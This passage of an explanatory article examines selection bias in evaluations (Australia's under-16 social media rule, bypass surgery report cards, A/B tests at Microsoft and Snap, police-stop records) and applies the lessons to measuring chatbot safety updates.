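eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. Most children could still use social media, so they had little reason to look for a substitute. The result doesn't show what they would do if platforms enforced the rule more strictly.

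The share of parents who didn't know their child used social media rose by ten percentage points. Some children may have become more secretive, or some parents may have assumed the rule had worked. eSafety also suggests that publicity before the rule may have made parents unusually aware of their children's use at the time of the first survey.

The number of children who reported using any social media fell from 703 to 680, or 3%, but the number whose parents knew or thought they used it fell from about 539 to 454, or 16%. A survey of only parents could therefore have shown a much larger fall in use than the children reported.

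### What else could explain the changes

The rule applies to the whole country, so eSafety has no unaffected group of Australian children for comparison. Seasonal differences also complicate comparisons between the surveys, because the first took place late in the school year and early in the summer holidays, and the second in March and April. Children reported doing more homework at the second survey, which eSafety thinks may be due to the time of year. The rise in messaging could also be seasonal.

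The children were also several months older at the follow-up. Older children are more likely to use social media, so the share with accounts might have risen slightly without the rule. In that case, the fall of 10 percentage points would understate the rule's effect.

Comparisons with teenagers just over 16 could help separate the rule's effects from those of these other changes. The three-month survey included 218 young people who had reached 16, but the report leaves them out. The Newcastle researchers compared teenagers on either side of the age limit, using a regression discontinuity design like the one described for Character.AI. In their study, daily use was stable at ages 12 to 13, fell slightly at 14 to 15 and rose among those over 16. If use at 14 to 15 would also have risen without the rule, the rule reduced it by more than the before-and-after figures show. Older teenagers are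 an imperfect comparison, though, because the rule can affect them through their younger friends.

eSafety plans to compare children who adhere to the restrictions with those who don't. This comparison would group children by something that happened after the rule began. Those who kept their accounts may have been keener on social media from the start, and any difference in their wellbeing could come from that. Allowing for each child's answers before the rule would reduce this problem but not remove it.

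All the survey figures depend on honest answers. Children might hide accounts from a government survey, especially if a parent is in the room. If one in ten of those who still had an account denied it, the true share at follow-up was 46.8%, and the fall was 5.6 points instead of 10.3. Others might exaggerate to protest against the rule. The phone data could expose some false answers, but only for a small and unusual group.

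The significant changes in average scores were small, at 0.09 to 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The largest would move a typical child from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. eSafety found no significant change in sleep, self-esteem, wellbeing or psychological distress, and 65.4% of children thought the rule had not affected them.

These results can't rule out an effect on the children who lost access. If losing every account improved wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations, and 13% of children lost them all, the average for all children would rise by only 0.04, less than half the smallest change that eSafety detected.

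### When children drop out of the survey

A cohort solves the selection problem only as long as its members keep answering the surveys. eSafety expects about half to drop out at each survey, leaving 750 to 1,000 pairs after 12 months and 450 to 560 after 24.

The families who remain may also come from a different mix of sources. Some belong to a panel whose members the Social Research Centre recruits at random, and others to panels that people choose to join. The company's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation Technical Report* (2026) estimates that 78% of the first group will still take part after two years, compared with 8% of the second. The random panel supplied 475 pairs at three months. If those were 96% of the pairs that started, as the company had expected, the random panel's share of the cohort would grow from about 12% to more than half after two years. Comparing everyone in the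 first survey with everyone in the last would then mean comparing different mixes of families.

eSafety avoids this by comparing only people who answered both surveys. The Social Research Centre also calculated weights to make those people resemble the original cohort:

1. Each person starts with the weight they had in the first survey.
2. A statistical model uses their characteristics and answers from that survey to estimate how likely they were to respond again. People from groups that were less likely to respond get a larger weight. If only half of a group responds, each remaining member counts twice.
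3. A final adjustment matches the sample to census figures for characteristics such as age, gender and state.

This works if dropping out depends only on what the researchers knew at the start. In an invented cohort of 1,000 children, 500 have accounts before a rule takes effect, and 100 of those children then lose theirs. The condition holds if 40% of the original account holders drop out, whether or not they lost their accounts, compared with 20% of the other children. It doesn't hold if 40% of the children who still have accounts drop out, perhaps because they don't want to admit it, compared with 20% of everyone else.

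| | Had an account before | Had an account after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 children | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Dropout depends on having an account at the start, unweighted | 42.9% | 34.3% | 8.6 points |
| The same, weighted | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Dropout depends on still having an account, unweighted | 44.4% | 33.3% | 11.1 points |
| The same, weighted | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5 points |

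In the first case, weighting gives the correct answer. In the second, it restores the correct starting figure but makes the estimated fall less accurate. The model treats all the original account holders alike, because the first survey couldn't record who would later keep an account. The error could also be in the opposite direction, if children who lost their accounts were the ones who stopped answering the survey.

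In the real survey, weighting made little difference. The unweighted count fell from 451 to 357 of the 803 children, a drop of 11.7 percentage points, compared with the published fall of 10.3. This is reassuring about the differences the researchers measured, but not about dropout that depends on what happened later. The Social Research Centre did not calculate how many of the families it invited at three months failed to respond, so outsiders can't judge how serious such dropout might be. Dropout can make account losses look more or less common than they were, although it can't create the losses that the remaining children reported.

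### Later results and other studies

eSafety scheduled its six-month survey for June and July 2026. In early December, eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation*, the page where it plans to post findings, showed no results from that survey.

Other studies also found that most children still used social media. The Newcastle team found that more than 85% of under-16s were still on restricted platforms. A survey by the data company Pureprofile found that 78% still used social media, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). It also described children moving to YouTube Kids and Discord. However, eSafety found that YouTube Kids use was almost unchanged, at 28.3% before the rule and 29.1% after.

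The newest study, published in December 2026, surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. This comparison is weaker evidence than following the same teenagers over time, because the two groups may have differed and much else could have changed in the more than two years between surveys.

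The studies differ more on how many children had faced an age check. The share was about two thirds in the Newcastle study and 44% (60 of 136) in the newest one, while Pureprofile found that 31% had undergone a face scan. Part of the difference comes from what counts as a check. One of the most common checks in the Newcastle study was asking children to state their age, which is easy to get past.

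After the three-month results, the government defended the rule by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). A law can be useful even if many people get around it. But the three-month survey could not show whether children had become safer online, because it measured only one online harm, problematic use, such as losing sleep to be online. eSafety left harms such as exposure to dangerous content to the six-month survey. The 12-month survey is scheduled for November and December 2026, the same time of year as the first one, so seasonal differences should matter much less.

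## Surgical report cards and the patients who were not operated on

The Australian survey kept counting children after they had lost their accounts, but a hospital's surgical records leave out patients whom the surgeon declines to operate on. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, and the rates fell. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) followed heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, and found that outcomes for the sicker patients had worsened.

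### Published death rates

In a bypass operation, a surgeon routes blood around a blocked heart artery. New York began collecting data on these operations in 1989. Its Department of Health started publishing death rates for each hospital in December 1990 and for each surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania started publishing both in November 1992.

The states adjusted the rates so that surgeons with sicker patients would not look worse. New York recorded about 40 conditions, such as diabetes and kidney failure, and used them to predict each patient's chance of dying in hospital. The risk-adjusted rate is the actual death rate divided by the predicted rate, multiplied by the state average (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004, *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*). If 6 patients die where the model predicted 4, and the state average is 3%, the risk-adjusted rate is 4.5%.

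Hannan and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, credited the programme with a significant part in a large fall in the death rate. They studied 57,187 bypass operations at all 30 hospitals in the state that performed them. From 1989 to 1992 the death rate fell from 3.52% to 2.78%, a drop of 21%, and the risk-adjusted rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45%, a drop of 41%.

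The second fall is larger because the patients' recorded risk rose, by about a third according to these figures. Some of that increase may be real, but some could come from more thorough paperwork, since a hospital gains from recording more illnesses when each one raises its predicted death rate.

Bypass surgery was also getting safer elsewhere. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) used data from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers most older Americans. Between 1987 and 1992, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationwide, so New York's rate ended about 17% lower than if it had followed the national trend. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) compared New York with Massachusetts, which had no report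 cards. According to Cutler and colleagues, that study found no significant difference between the two states in how much death rates fell from 1990 to 1992.

### What risk adjustment misses

Surgeons can lower their death rates by operating better or by declining the patients most likely to die. In a survey cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63% of cardiac surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier bypass candidates, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes another survey, in which 66% of New York surgeons were less willing to take a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state did not publish results for operations on torn aortas.

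Risk adjustment is meant to remove this incentive, but it can account only for risks recorded in the database. A form may record that a patient has diabetes but not how severe or complicated it is, which the surgeon can assess by examining the patient.

In an invented example, 100 patients have the same recorded illnesses, and the model predicts a 5% risk of death for each. The surgeon can tell that 80 of them have a 2.5% risk and the other 20 have a 15% risk. The state average is 5%.

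| What the surgeon does | Operations | Deaths after surgery | Predicted deaths | Risk-adjusted rate | Deaths among all 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operates on everyone | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5% | 5 |
| Declines the 20, who have a 25% risk without surgery | 80 | 2 | 4 | 2.5% | 7 |
| Declines the 20, who have a 10% risk without surgery | 80 | 2 | 4 | 2.5% | 4 |

Declining the 20 patients halves the surgeon's published death rate, even though the operations are no safer. The published rate is the same in the second and third rows. But two more patients die in the second row than if the surgeon had operated on the 20, while one fewer dies in the third, so there the surgeon was right to decline.

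Hannan and colleagues found that deaths matched their model's predictions at all ten levels of severity. That agreement can't rule out hidden selection, because if every surgeon in the state declined patients like the 20, a model fitted to the remaining operations would predict a 2.5% risk and still match the results.

Dranove and colleagues argue that surgeons would have reasons to avoid sick patients even without this hidden knowledge. If skill matters most in difficult cases, a weak surgeon who takes only healthy patients is hard to tell from a good one. Luck matters too, because sick patients' results are harder to predict and each surgeon operates on few such patients. A few unlucky deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation, but a few lucky survivals would not help it as much.

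### Everyone with a heart attack

Dranove and colleagues needed a group that surgeons could not choose, so that it would include the patients whom surgeons declined. They used heart attack patients. Bypass surgery is usually planned in advance, but a heart attack is an emergency, and most people who survive the first moments go to hospital. Report cards should therefore have little effect on who is in the group. They checked this and found that the rate of heart attacks among older people had not changed differently in the two states.

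They used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 for 1.77 million heart attack patients aged 65 or over, and followed each patient for a year. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, using the same difference-in-differences method used for Reddit's bans. They measured how ill patients had been by the cost of their hospital care in the year before the heart attack, which a surgeon's later decisions could not affect.

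Between 1990 and 1994, this earlier cost fell by 7% among bypass patients in the two states, from $4,850 to $4,511, and barely changed among those elsewhere. Among heart attack patients, it rose by 8.5% in the two states and 9.4% elsewhere. Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were therefore healthier before surgery than in earlier years, even though older people with heart disease there were not getting healthier overall. In the full analysis, report cards reduced the severity of illness among patients selected for bypass by about 4% to 5%.

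The next table shows the estimated effects on patients in the year after their heart attack. "Sicker" patients are the 29% who had been in hospital during the year before it. The ranges cover two assumptions, that New York's report cards began to influence doctors in 1991 or in 1993.

| Effect of report cards | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | +0.8 to +1.4 points | −0.1 to +0.2 points |
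| Had angioplasty | −1.0 to −1.7 points | −1.5 to −1.7 points |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 points | +2.1 points |
| Returned to hospital with another heart attack | −0.1 points | +0.4 points |
| Died | +0.1 to +0.4 points | +0.4 to +0.8 points |
| Cost of hospital care | about +3% | +5% to +6% |

Healthier patients had more bypass operations, at greater cost, and gained little. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery from inside with a balloon, and did not have more bypasses. More of them returned to hospital with heart failure, an outcome that affected about 9% of all heart attack patients. Better survival can't explain the extra readmissions, because deaths among sicker patients did not fall. The increase in their deaths was statistically significant under only one of the two assumptions.

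One benefit of the report cards was that teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a rough stand-in for good hospitals, treated more of the severely ill heart attack patients. But costs rose and sicker patients did worse, so the researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in their first few years.

The harm to sicker patients is surprisingly large for such a small change in treatment. For every 100 of them, there were about 2 fewer angioplasties and about 2 more readmissions for heart failure, so the lost procedures are unlikely to be the whole cause. Patients also waited longer for treatment, and the researchers suggest that hospitals became more cautious in ways the data don't show. Only two states were in the treated group, so something else that changed there could also have contributed. The rise in heart failure readmissions was still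 about 1.5 percentage points when the researchers used only three nearby states for comparison, and about 1.6 when they allowed for a separate trend in the two states.

### Two denominators, opposite signs

Dranove and colleagues then applied the same method to 968,000 bypass patients, the group earlier studies had examined. Deaths within a year fell by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points, whereas among heart attack patients they had risen by 0.45 points, a result on the border of statistical significance. The same report cards therefore appear to have reduced deaths among bypass patients while possibly increasing them among heart attack patients.

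The researchers attribute the fall among bypass patients to surgeons choosing healthier ones, which is plausible but unproven. The fall was about as large after they adjusted for whether patients had been in hospital the year before, so the cause must be either better surgery or differences in health that this measure does not capture.

The two groups also contain mostly different people. Only about a quarter of older bypass patients had had a heart attack, and 16% of older heart attack patients had a bypass in 1994. Surgery could have become safer for the other three quarters of bypass patients while people with heart attacks were treated worse. Patients who had not had a heart attack and were turned away by a surgeon are in neither group.

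### Evidence of real improvement

Some studies found little sign that surgeons avoided risky patients. Peterson and colleagues found that older New Yorkers became more likely to have a bypass after a heart attack. Dranove and colleagues also found an overall increase, but showed that it went entirely to healthier patients. Both studies counted everyone with a heart attack, so their conclusions differ because the overall rate averages healthier and sicker patients together.

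Patients can also go to another state for surgery, much as chatbot users can switch to another app. Cutler and colleagues cite a study that found more of the high-risk bypass patients were leaving New York for surgery. Peterson and colleagues found that the share of all older New York bypass patients who had surgery in another state fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. Both findings can be true, because a fall among lower-risk patients could outweigh a rise among high-risk patients.

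The best evidence of real improvement comes from Cutler and colleagues, who compared hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999. Hospitals performed about 10% fewer bypasses in the year after the state first identified them as having a high death rate. They lost low-risk patients and kept high-risk ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they were turning away the sick. Their risk-adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an earlier average of 3.8%.

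Some of that fall was probably due to chance, since a hospital is most likely to be singled out after an unusually bad period. The study can't detect a reluctance shared by all New York surgeons, because every hospital in it had report cards. And it measured risk with the state's own database, so it could have missed selection based on risks the database didn't record.

Hannan, Siu and Kumar (1997) asked whether New York's system penalised surgeons who took difficult cases. For 41 of 87 surgeons, the risk-adjusted death rate for all their patients was at least as low as the rate for their low-risk patients alone, and the researchers found no systematic penalty. This is good evidence that the adjustment was reasonably fair to surgeons for the patients they accepted. It can't show how many patients surgeons declined, or whether they trusted the adjustment.

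Later evidence is also mixed. Medical Xpress' *Mandatory public reporting of coronary artery bypass grafting* (2018) describes a study which found that, after Massachusetts adopted report cards, its risk-adjusted death rates were consistently lower than national ones. Several high-risk characteristics were less common among the state's bypass patients, yet their predicted death rate was no lower than the national figure. Kelham, Wragg and Jones report in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (2019) that systematic reviews find mostly positive effects on patients, though the underlying studies vary widely.

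Different denominators explain much of the disagreement about deaths, but not all of it. The American College of Cardiology's *Association of Public Reporting for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention With Utilization and Outcomes* (2012) summarises a comparison of about 98,000 Medicare heart attack patients in states with and without public reports on angioplasty. Like Dranove and colleagues, the researchers counted everyone with a heart attack. Patients in the reporting states, especially the sickest, had fewer angioplasties, but overall death rates did not differ. Perhaps some of the missing procedures would not have helped, as in the last row of the invented example.

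### Choosing the population before the decision

Researchers can avoid this kind of selection if they define the population by a condition that exists before the decision under study. For bypass surgery that condition is heart disease, and hospitals reliably record one form of it, heart attacks. Dranove and colleagues suggest that the New York and Pennsylvania report cards may have been flawed because they covered everyone who had a procedure instead of everyone with an illness. They call for studies of whether reporting by illness would work better. California and Wisconsin already published death rates by illness, and the researchers found no robust evidence that surgeons there had shifted towards healthier patients.

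The policy must also not affect who is recorded as having the condition. New York later stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, in its reports on angioplasty. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) reports that these patients then became 28% more likely to have the procedure, compared with 9% in other states, and that their risk of dying in hospital fell faster. This is strong evidence that the reports had been discouraging treatment. But the change also gave doctors a reason to record shock in borderline patients, who were more likely to survive, so these figures may overstate both effects.

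For a chatbot, the equivalent population is everyone who was at risk before the company changed the product, whether or not they still use the chatbot. The company could identify some of them from earlier conversations, but this group is much harder to observe than heart attack patients. No single kind of institution records everyone in a mental health crisis, and many people in crisis never mention it to a chatbot. The company would also have to infer risk from what people write, and would sometimes be wrong.

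Following these people afterwards is harder still. Medicare pays for care at many hospitals, so researchers could use its records to trace a patient whom one surgeon had declined. No organisation holds a similar record of someone's conversations across ChatGPT, Claude and a small companion app. Growing isolation or a deepening delusion may also leave no record, unlike a death or a hospital admission.

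Even with complete records, the company would need a comparison group, because people it identifies during a crisis often improve with time, whatever the chatbot does. If the company releases an update to everyone at once, it has no such group.

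## Finding and correcting the problem in a company's own logs

Unlike the researchers who studied surgeons and Reddit, a company that updates its chatbot can decide who gets the update first. If it assigns users at random, its analysts can first check whether the update changed which conversations took place, then compare how often those conversations go wrong.

### Counts before rates

The first check is whether the number of users assigned to each version matches the planned split. If a company splits users evenly but finds 1,000 in one group and 900 in the other, something is wrong with the assignment or the records. Experimenters call this sample ratio mismatch. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), which draws on thousands of experiments at Microsoft, recommends a chi-square test to calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. A mismatch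 usually means that selection bias is severe enough to invalidate the experiment.

MSN.com once increased the number of slides in its home page slideshow from 12 to 16. Engagement seemed to fall, and the group with the extra slides had fewer users than expected. Some people had used the slideshow so much that a filter mistook them for bots and removed them from the analysis. After Microsoft adjusted the filter, the shortfall disappeared and engagement turned out to have risen. A chatbot company could make a similar mistake if its analysis excludes suspected spam accounts or users who refuse to share their data, and a safety update changes how many of them there are.

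If the assigned groups match, the next step is to count what those users did. In the chatbot example, with 1,000 users randomly assigned to each version, the counts are:

| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Users with at least one conversation | 1,000 | 940 | −6% |
| Conversations | 11,000 | 9,800 | −11% |
| Conversations by users at high risk before the update | 2,000 | 800 | −60% |
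| Undesired responses per 100 conversations | 0.99 | 0.50 | −50% |

The first row shows that the random assignment worked. The next three show that the update changed who used the chatbot and how much, so the fall in the last row doesn't establish that the replies improved. Counting only users would miss high-risk users who stay but talk less, and counting conversations would miss shorter sessions, which show up only in a count of turns. One person's conversations tend to rise and fall together, so the analyst should test the average number per assigned user instead of treating each conversation as independent.

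Splitting the counts by earlier risk matters most when few users are at risk. Suppose 0.15% of users are at high risk, 90% of all users would normally be active in a given month, and the update drives away half of the high-risk users. The company would need roughly 3 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in active users. If it had identified the high-risk users beforehand and counted them separately, about 20 of them in each group would be enough.

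### A mismatch in a single measure

Two groups can match in size even when a measure covers different things in each. In another MSN.com test, home page links opened in a new browser tab for one group and in the same tab for the other. The home page seemed to load 8.32% more slowly for the new-tab group, although the change was a single line of code.

That group had also loaded the home page 7.8% fewer times. People in the other group returned to it with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from a copy stored on their computer. With new tabs, the home page stayed open, so those fast reloads never happened and the average got worse. A chatbot's rate can similarly improve because the worst conversations are missing.

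Dmitriev and colleagues recommend breaking such a measure into parts until one part covers the same thing in both groups. Here that meant comparing only the page loads that did not come from the back button. For a chatbot, a good candidate is the first reply each user receives after assignment. If the company doesn't announce the update, users can't have reacted to it before they see that reply, so both groups will have the same kinds of people asking the same kinds of questions. The comparison is fair for these first replies, but it can't detect failures that appear only later in a conversation.

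Reporting the numerator and denominator of a ratio separately also helps. When MSN.com moved a group of links higher up its home page, the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40%. Clicks had risen by 74%, but the number of times users saw the links had risen by 200%.

Analysts can also create a mismatch by grouping users according to something the update affects. In a Bing experiment, visits per user rose both among people who had seen a certain kind of extra link and among people who had not, but did not change significantly overall. The new version had shown the links to fewer people. Those who no longer saw the links were less active than people who still did but more active than people who never had, so moving them into the second group raised both averages.

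### Users with no value to average

Snap had the same problem when it measured how fast Snapchat ran. If someone never opens the camera during an experiment, there is no camera delay to record. Xie and colleagues point out that the missing delay can't be replaced with zero, although zero works for most measures of use. Someone who sent no messages can be recorded as sending zero, but a delay of zero would mean that the camera opened instantly.

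Their check compares the share of users in each group who have any value for a measure, and raises an alert if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000. They applied it to 11 performance measures in 61 experiments that had changed how many days people used Snapchat. In more than 20% of those experiments, most of the measures failed the check.

They propose two remedies, both of which sort users by type of phone and by how active they were before the experiment:

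- Imputation fills in each missing value with one drawn at random from similar users in the same experimental group.
- Matching leaves out users with no value and reweights the rest, so that both groups have the same mix of phones and earlier activity.

Xie and colleagues tried these on four real experiments that should not have affected performance, so any significant difference was probably a false alarm. The table gives the estimated difference between groups, with p-values in brackets.

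| Users with a value, new and old version | No correction | Imputation | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.79%, 68.24% | −2.11 (0.03) | 0.70 (0.43) | −0.11 (0.91) |
| 54.25%, 54.35% | 1.87 (0.02) | 0.94 (0.17) | 0.26 (0.75) |
| 85.24%, 85.05% | −0.77 (0.59) | −0.30 (0.83) | −0.31 (0.83) |
| 89.32%, 89.39% | 2.32 (under 0.001) | 1.89 (under 0.001) | 1.53 (0.001) |

The remedies removed the false alarm in the first two experiments but not in the fourth, which had the smallest gap in missing users. A small gap therefore does not prove that the bias is small. The new version could drive away some people and attract about as many others, leaving the total almost unchanged. The fourth experiment may also have had a real effect on performance that its designers did not expect.

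Both remedies, like standardisation, assume that among people with similar phones and earlier activity, those with missing values resemble those without. Snap also considered Lee's trimming bounds, but found such methods either too imprecise or too restrictive in their assumptions for its purposes.

If a chatbot user had no conversations, a company can correctly record zero bad replies for that user, but not a zero for the share of replies that met the policy, the average quality score or the satisfaction rating. A company that counts bad replies per assigned user should also count good ones, because both counts fall when people leave.

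### Releasing an update in random order

A company can run this kind of experiment without withholding an update permanently. In a staggered rollout, it divides users into groups at random and gives each group the update at a different time. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. With four groups and a one-week interval, the first group can be compared with three waiting groups in the first week, two in the second and one in the third. News events and school holidays affect all the groups alike, so they don't distort the comparison as they would a before-and-after comparison.

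The order in which users get the update has to be random. If the company starts with paying customers or one country, the groups may differ in risk from the beginning. Even a random rollout loses its comparison group once everyone has the update, which is a problem if people leave slowly. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that users take about three months to adjust to changes on a platform. A three-week rollout might therefore detect better replies but miss much of the later movement to other services. Keeping a small group on the old version for longer would help.

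### Leaving some people on the worse model

One objection to a control group is that it leaves at-risk people talking to a model the company believes is less safe. Even a week on the older model could matter for someone who is suicidal. Platform experiments have also drawn criticism for lacking consent and oversight, especially after Facebook altered users' feeds to study their moods.

The harm from delaying a helpful update depends on how many people wait. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and an update reduces undesired responses from 2 to 1 per 100 users a week. Compared with an immediate release, the four-group rollout would cause 15,000 extra undesired responses. Keeping a random 1% of users on the old version for 12 weeks would cause 1,200. If the update turned out to be harmful, the same delays would protect people. Many companies already release software gradually for technical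 reasons, so choosing the order at random adds no delay.

The company should also decide in advance when it would end the experiment early. Dmitriev and colleagues warn that checking results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one produces too many false positives. With five equally spaced checks, each using the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. They suggest either deciding only at a fixed time or using a stricter threshold to account for the extra checks. The stricter threshold suits safety better, because a company should not ignore clear signs of harm until a scheduled date.

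A stopping rule needs to use both undesired responses per assigned user and counts of who is still active. If it uses the rate per conversation instead, an update that only drives away high-risk users could trigger an early release to everyone.

These replies are persuasive when the company is unsure whether a measure helps, as with session limits, break reminders or a cooler tone. They are much weaker when there is other strong evidence that it does. OpenAI's October 2025 model, for example, did much better than its predecessor on the same difficult prompts. It would be hard to defend withholding such a model from people in crisis only to measure how many would leave. The company could instead give everyone the better model and randomise a less urgent part of the change.

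### When only the logs exist

If a company has released an update to everyone, its logs contain no comparison group and no record of the conversations that the update prevented. Researchers who study police violence have a similar problem, since police records usually begin when an officer stops someone and so leave out people whom officers saw but let pass.

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows how this can hide discrimination. In an invented example, officers see 200 white and 200 minority civilians. In each group, 100 are committing a serious offence and 100 a trivial one. Officers stop everyone committing a serious offence, but only the minority civilians committing a trivial one. They use force in 20% of stops for serious offences and 4% of stops for trivial ones, regardless of race.

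| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by officers | 200 | 200 |
| Stopped | 100 | 200 |
| Subjected to force | 20 | 24 |
| Force per 100 stops | 20 | 12 |

The records make it look as if officers treat minority civilians more gently, even though officers use force on them more often. The extra stops for trivial offences are rarely violent, so they lower the share of stops involving force.

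To correct this, researchers need to know what share of minority stops would not have happened if the person had been white. Knox and colleagues call this share ρ (rho). Officers would not have used force in those encounters, because there would have been no stop. The effect of race on force in minority stops is therefore:

effect = (force rate in minority stops − force rate in white stops) + ρ × force rate in white stops

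In the example, ρ is 50%, so the effect is (12% − 20%) + 0.5 × 20% = 2 percentage points. Over 200 stops, that is 4 extra uses of force, which is the true difference.

Police records can't be used to estimate ρ, because almost any value is consistent with them. Knox and colleagues took it from earlier research on the New York police. One study implied that 32% of stops of Black civilians were discriminatory, and another, using a different method, implied at least 34%. Knox and colleagues then reanalysed about 5 million stops from 2003 to 2013. The share of uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians that appeared discriminatory was about 10% when they ignored selection and 39% after they corrected for it.

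Simple arithmetic gives almost the same answer. If force was 90% as common in white stops as in minority stops, and 32% of minority stops would not have happened to white people, then 61% of the force (0.68 × 0.90) would still have occurred, and the other 39% was due to race.

Even a known ρ gives only bounds on the effect across all stops, including those of white people, because the records don't show how much of the force against minority civilians occurred in discriminatory stops and how much in stops that would have happened anyway. For handcuffing, the uncorrected estimate was 0.4 extra cases per 1,000 stops if the civilian was Hispanic instead of white, and the corrected lower bound was 13.0. A *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in the bounds for Black civilians, but the conclusions did not change.

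The method also assumes that officers never stop a white person they would have let pass if that person had belonged to a minority, and that encounters with the same recorded circumstances are comparable. *Post-treatment problems* (2025), which also uses police stops as an example, cautions that unrecorded differences between encounters would remain a problem even without the selection.

### Two responses to the police study

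Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, agree that ignoring selection can greatly understate the disparity, but object to focusing on people whom the police stopped. They show that the effect among those people can have the opposite sign to the effect across all encounters. They instead estimate how many times higher the risk of force is for minority civilians in any encounter:

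true ratio = ratio in the records × (minority-to-white ratio among stops ÷ minority-to-white ratio among encounters)

In the invented example, the ratio in the records is 12% ÷ 20% = 0.6. Officers encounter equal numbers of minority and white civilians but stop twice as many minority civilians, so the true ratio is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. This matches the 24 uses of force against minority civilians and 20 against white civilians. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the uncorrected approach could understate the effect in New York by a factor of 10 or more. Their estimate is weakest on the number of encounters, which nobody records and which they had to approximate with a general population survey and a national survey about contact with the police.

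In a randomised chatbot experiment, the company knows that missing number because it chose how many users to assign to each version. In the example, the new version's rate of undesired responses per conversation is 0.505 times the old version's, and it has 0.891 times as many conversations. Multiplying the two gives 0.45, the ratio of 49 undesired responses to 109.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) offer a more direct rebuttal in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*. They argue that researchers can study a later decision using selected records, even if discrimination affected who was selected. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge the person arrested. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race. If researchers have all the relevant information the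 prosecutor had, they can compare similar cases and estimate whether race affected the charge.

Knox and colleagues consider that condition implausible for the use of force during a stop, because an officer's suspicion may influence both the decision to stop someone and the decision to use force, and records rarely capture that suspicion. The two positions are compatible, since much less of what influences a decision goes unrecorded when a prosecutor works from a written file than when an officer acts on the street.

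A chatbot is closer to the prosecutor, because the conversation's text contains most of what the model used to write its reply. A fixed-prompt comparison can therefore fairly test how two models reply to the selected conversations, but it can't show how many other conversations the update prevented.

Applying Knox and colleagues' approach to a chatbot would require a similar outside figure: the share of earlier conversations that would not have taken place with the new version. Even that might not be enough. In the example, the original 11,000 conversations contained 109 undesired responses, and 1,200 of those conversations disappear. The missing conversations could have included all 109 undesired responses or none of them, so the old model's rate in the remaining 9,800 could have been anything from 0% to 1.1%, compared with 0.5% for the new model. In general, these bounds can't rule out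 that the replies got worse if the missing conversations outnumber the original undesired responses, which for a failure that affects 1% of conversations means losing just over 1% of them.

### Four failures on Twitter

A company can also compare users who chose a safety setting with users who didn't, and adjust for differences between them. This avoids forcing an experiment on anyone. In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022) tested this method on four Twitter features for which the company also had randomised experiments, each involving millions of users.

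The features were personalised phone notifications, personalised emails, an algorithmic timeline and a filter that removed low-quality notifications. In each experiment, the control group never got the feature. The treatment group had it by default but could turn it off, and between 1% and 10% did. The researchers first calculated the true effect from the experiment. They then ignored the control group and compared people who kept the feature with people who turned it off, as a company without an experiment would have to.

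They tried a simple comparison and three methods of adjustment, using up to 12 characteristics such as account age and number of followers. None came close to the experimental results. For the notifications, emails and timeline, every method gave an estimate with the wrong sign, so personalisation seemed to reduce time on Twitter when it actually increased it. For the filter, which reduced how often users blocked strangers, the methods got the direction right but exaggerated the effect by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

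One of the methods had made the two groups similar on almost all 12 recorded characteristics, but that similarity did not guarantee a correct answer. People who turn off a feature may be unusually keen users, or may know that they will enjoy the site more without it. Milli and colleagues see a contradiction in adjusting for such choices. Doing so requires understanding why users make them, yet platforms offer the choices because they can't predict what each user wants.

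Detailed records of earlier behaviour might have worked better than the 12 characteristics, which were mostly basic account details. Twitter's users could also turn the features off at any time, so there was no natural starting date from which to measure earlier behaviour. Still, three of the four estimates had the wrong sign, which is a strong reason not to judge a safety setting by comparing people who use it with people who don't.

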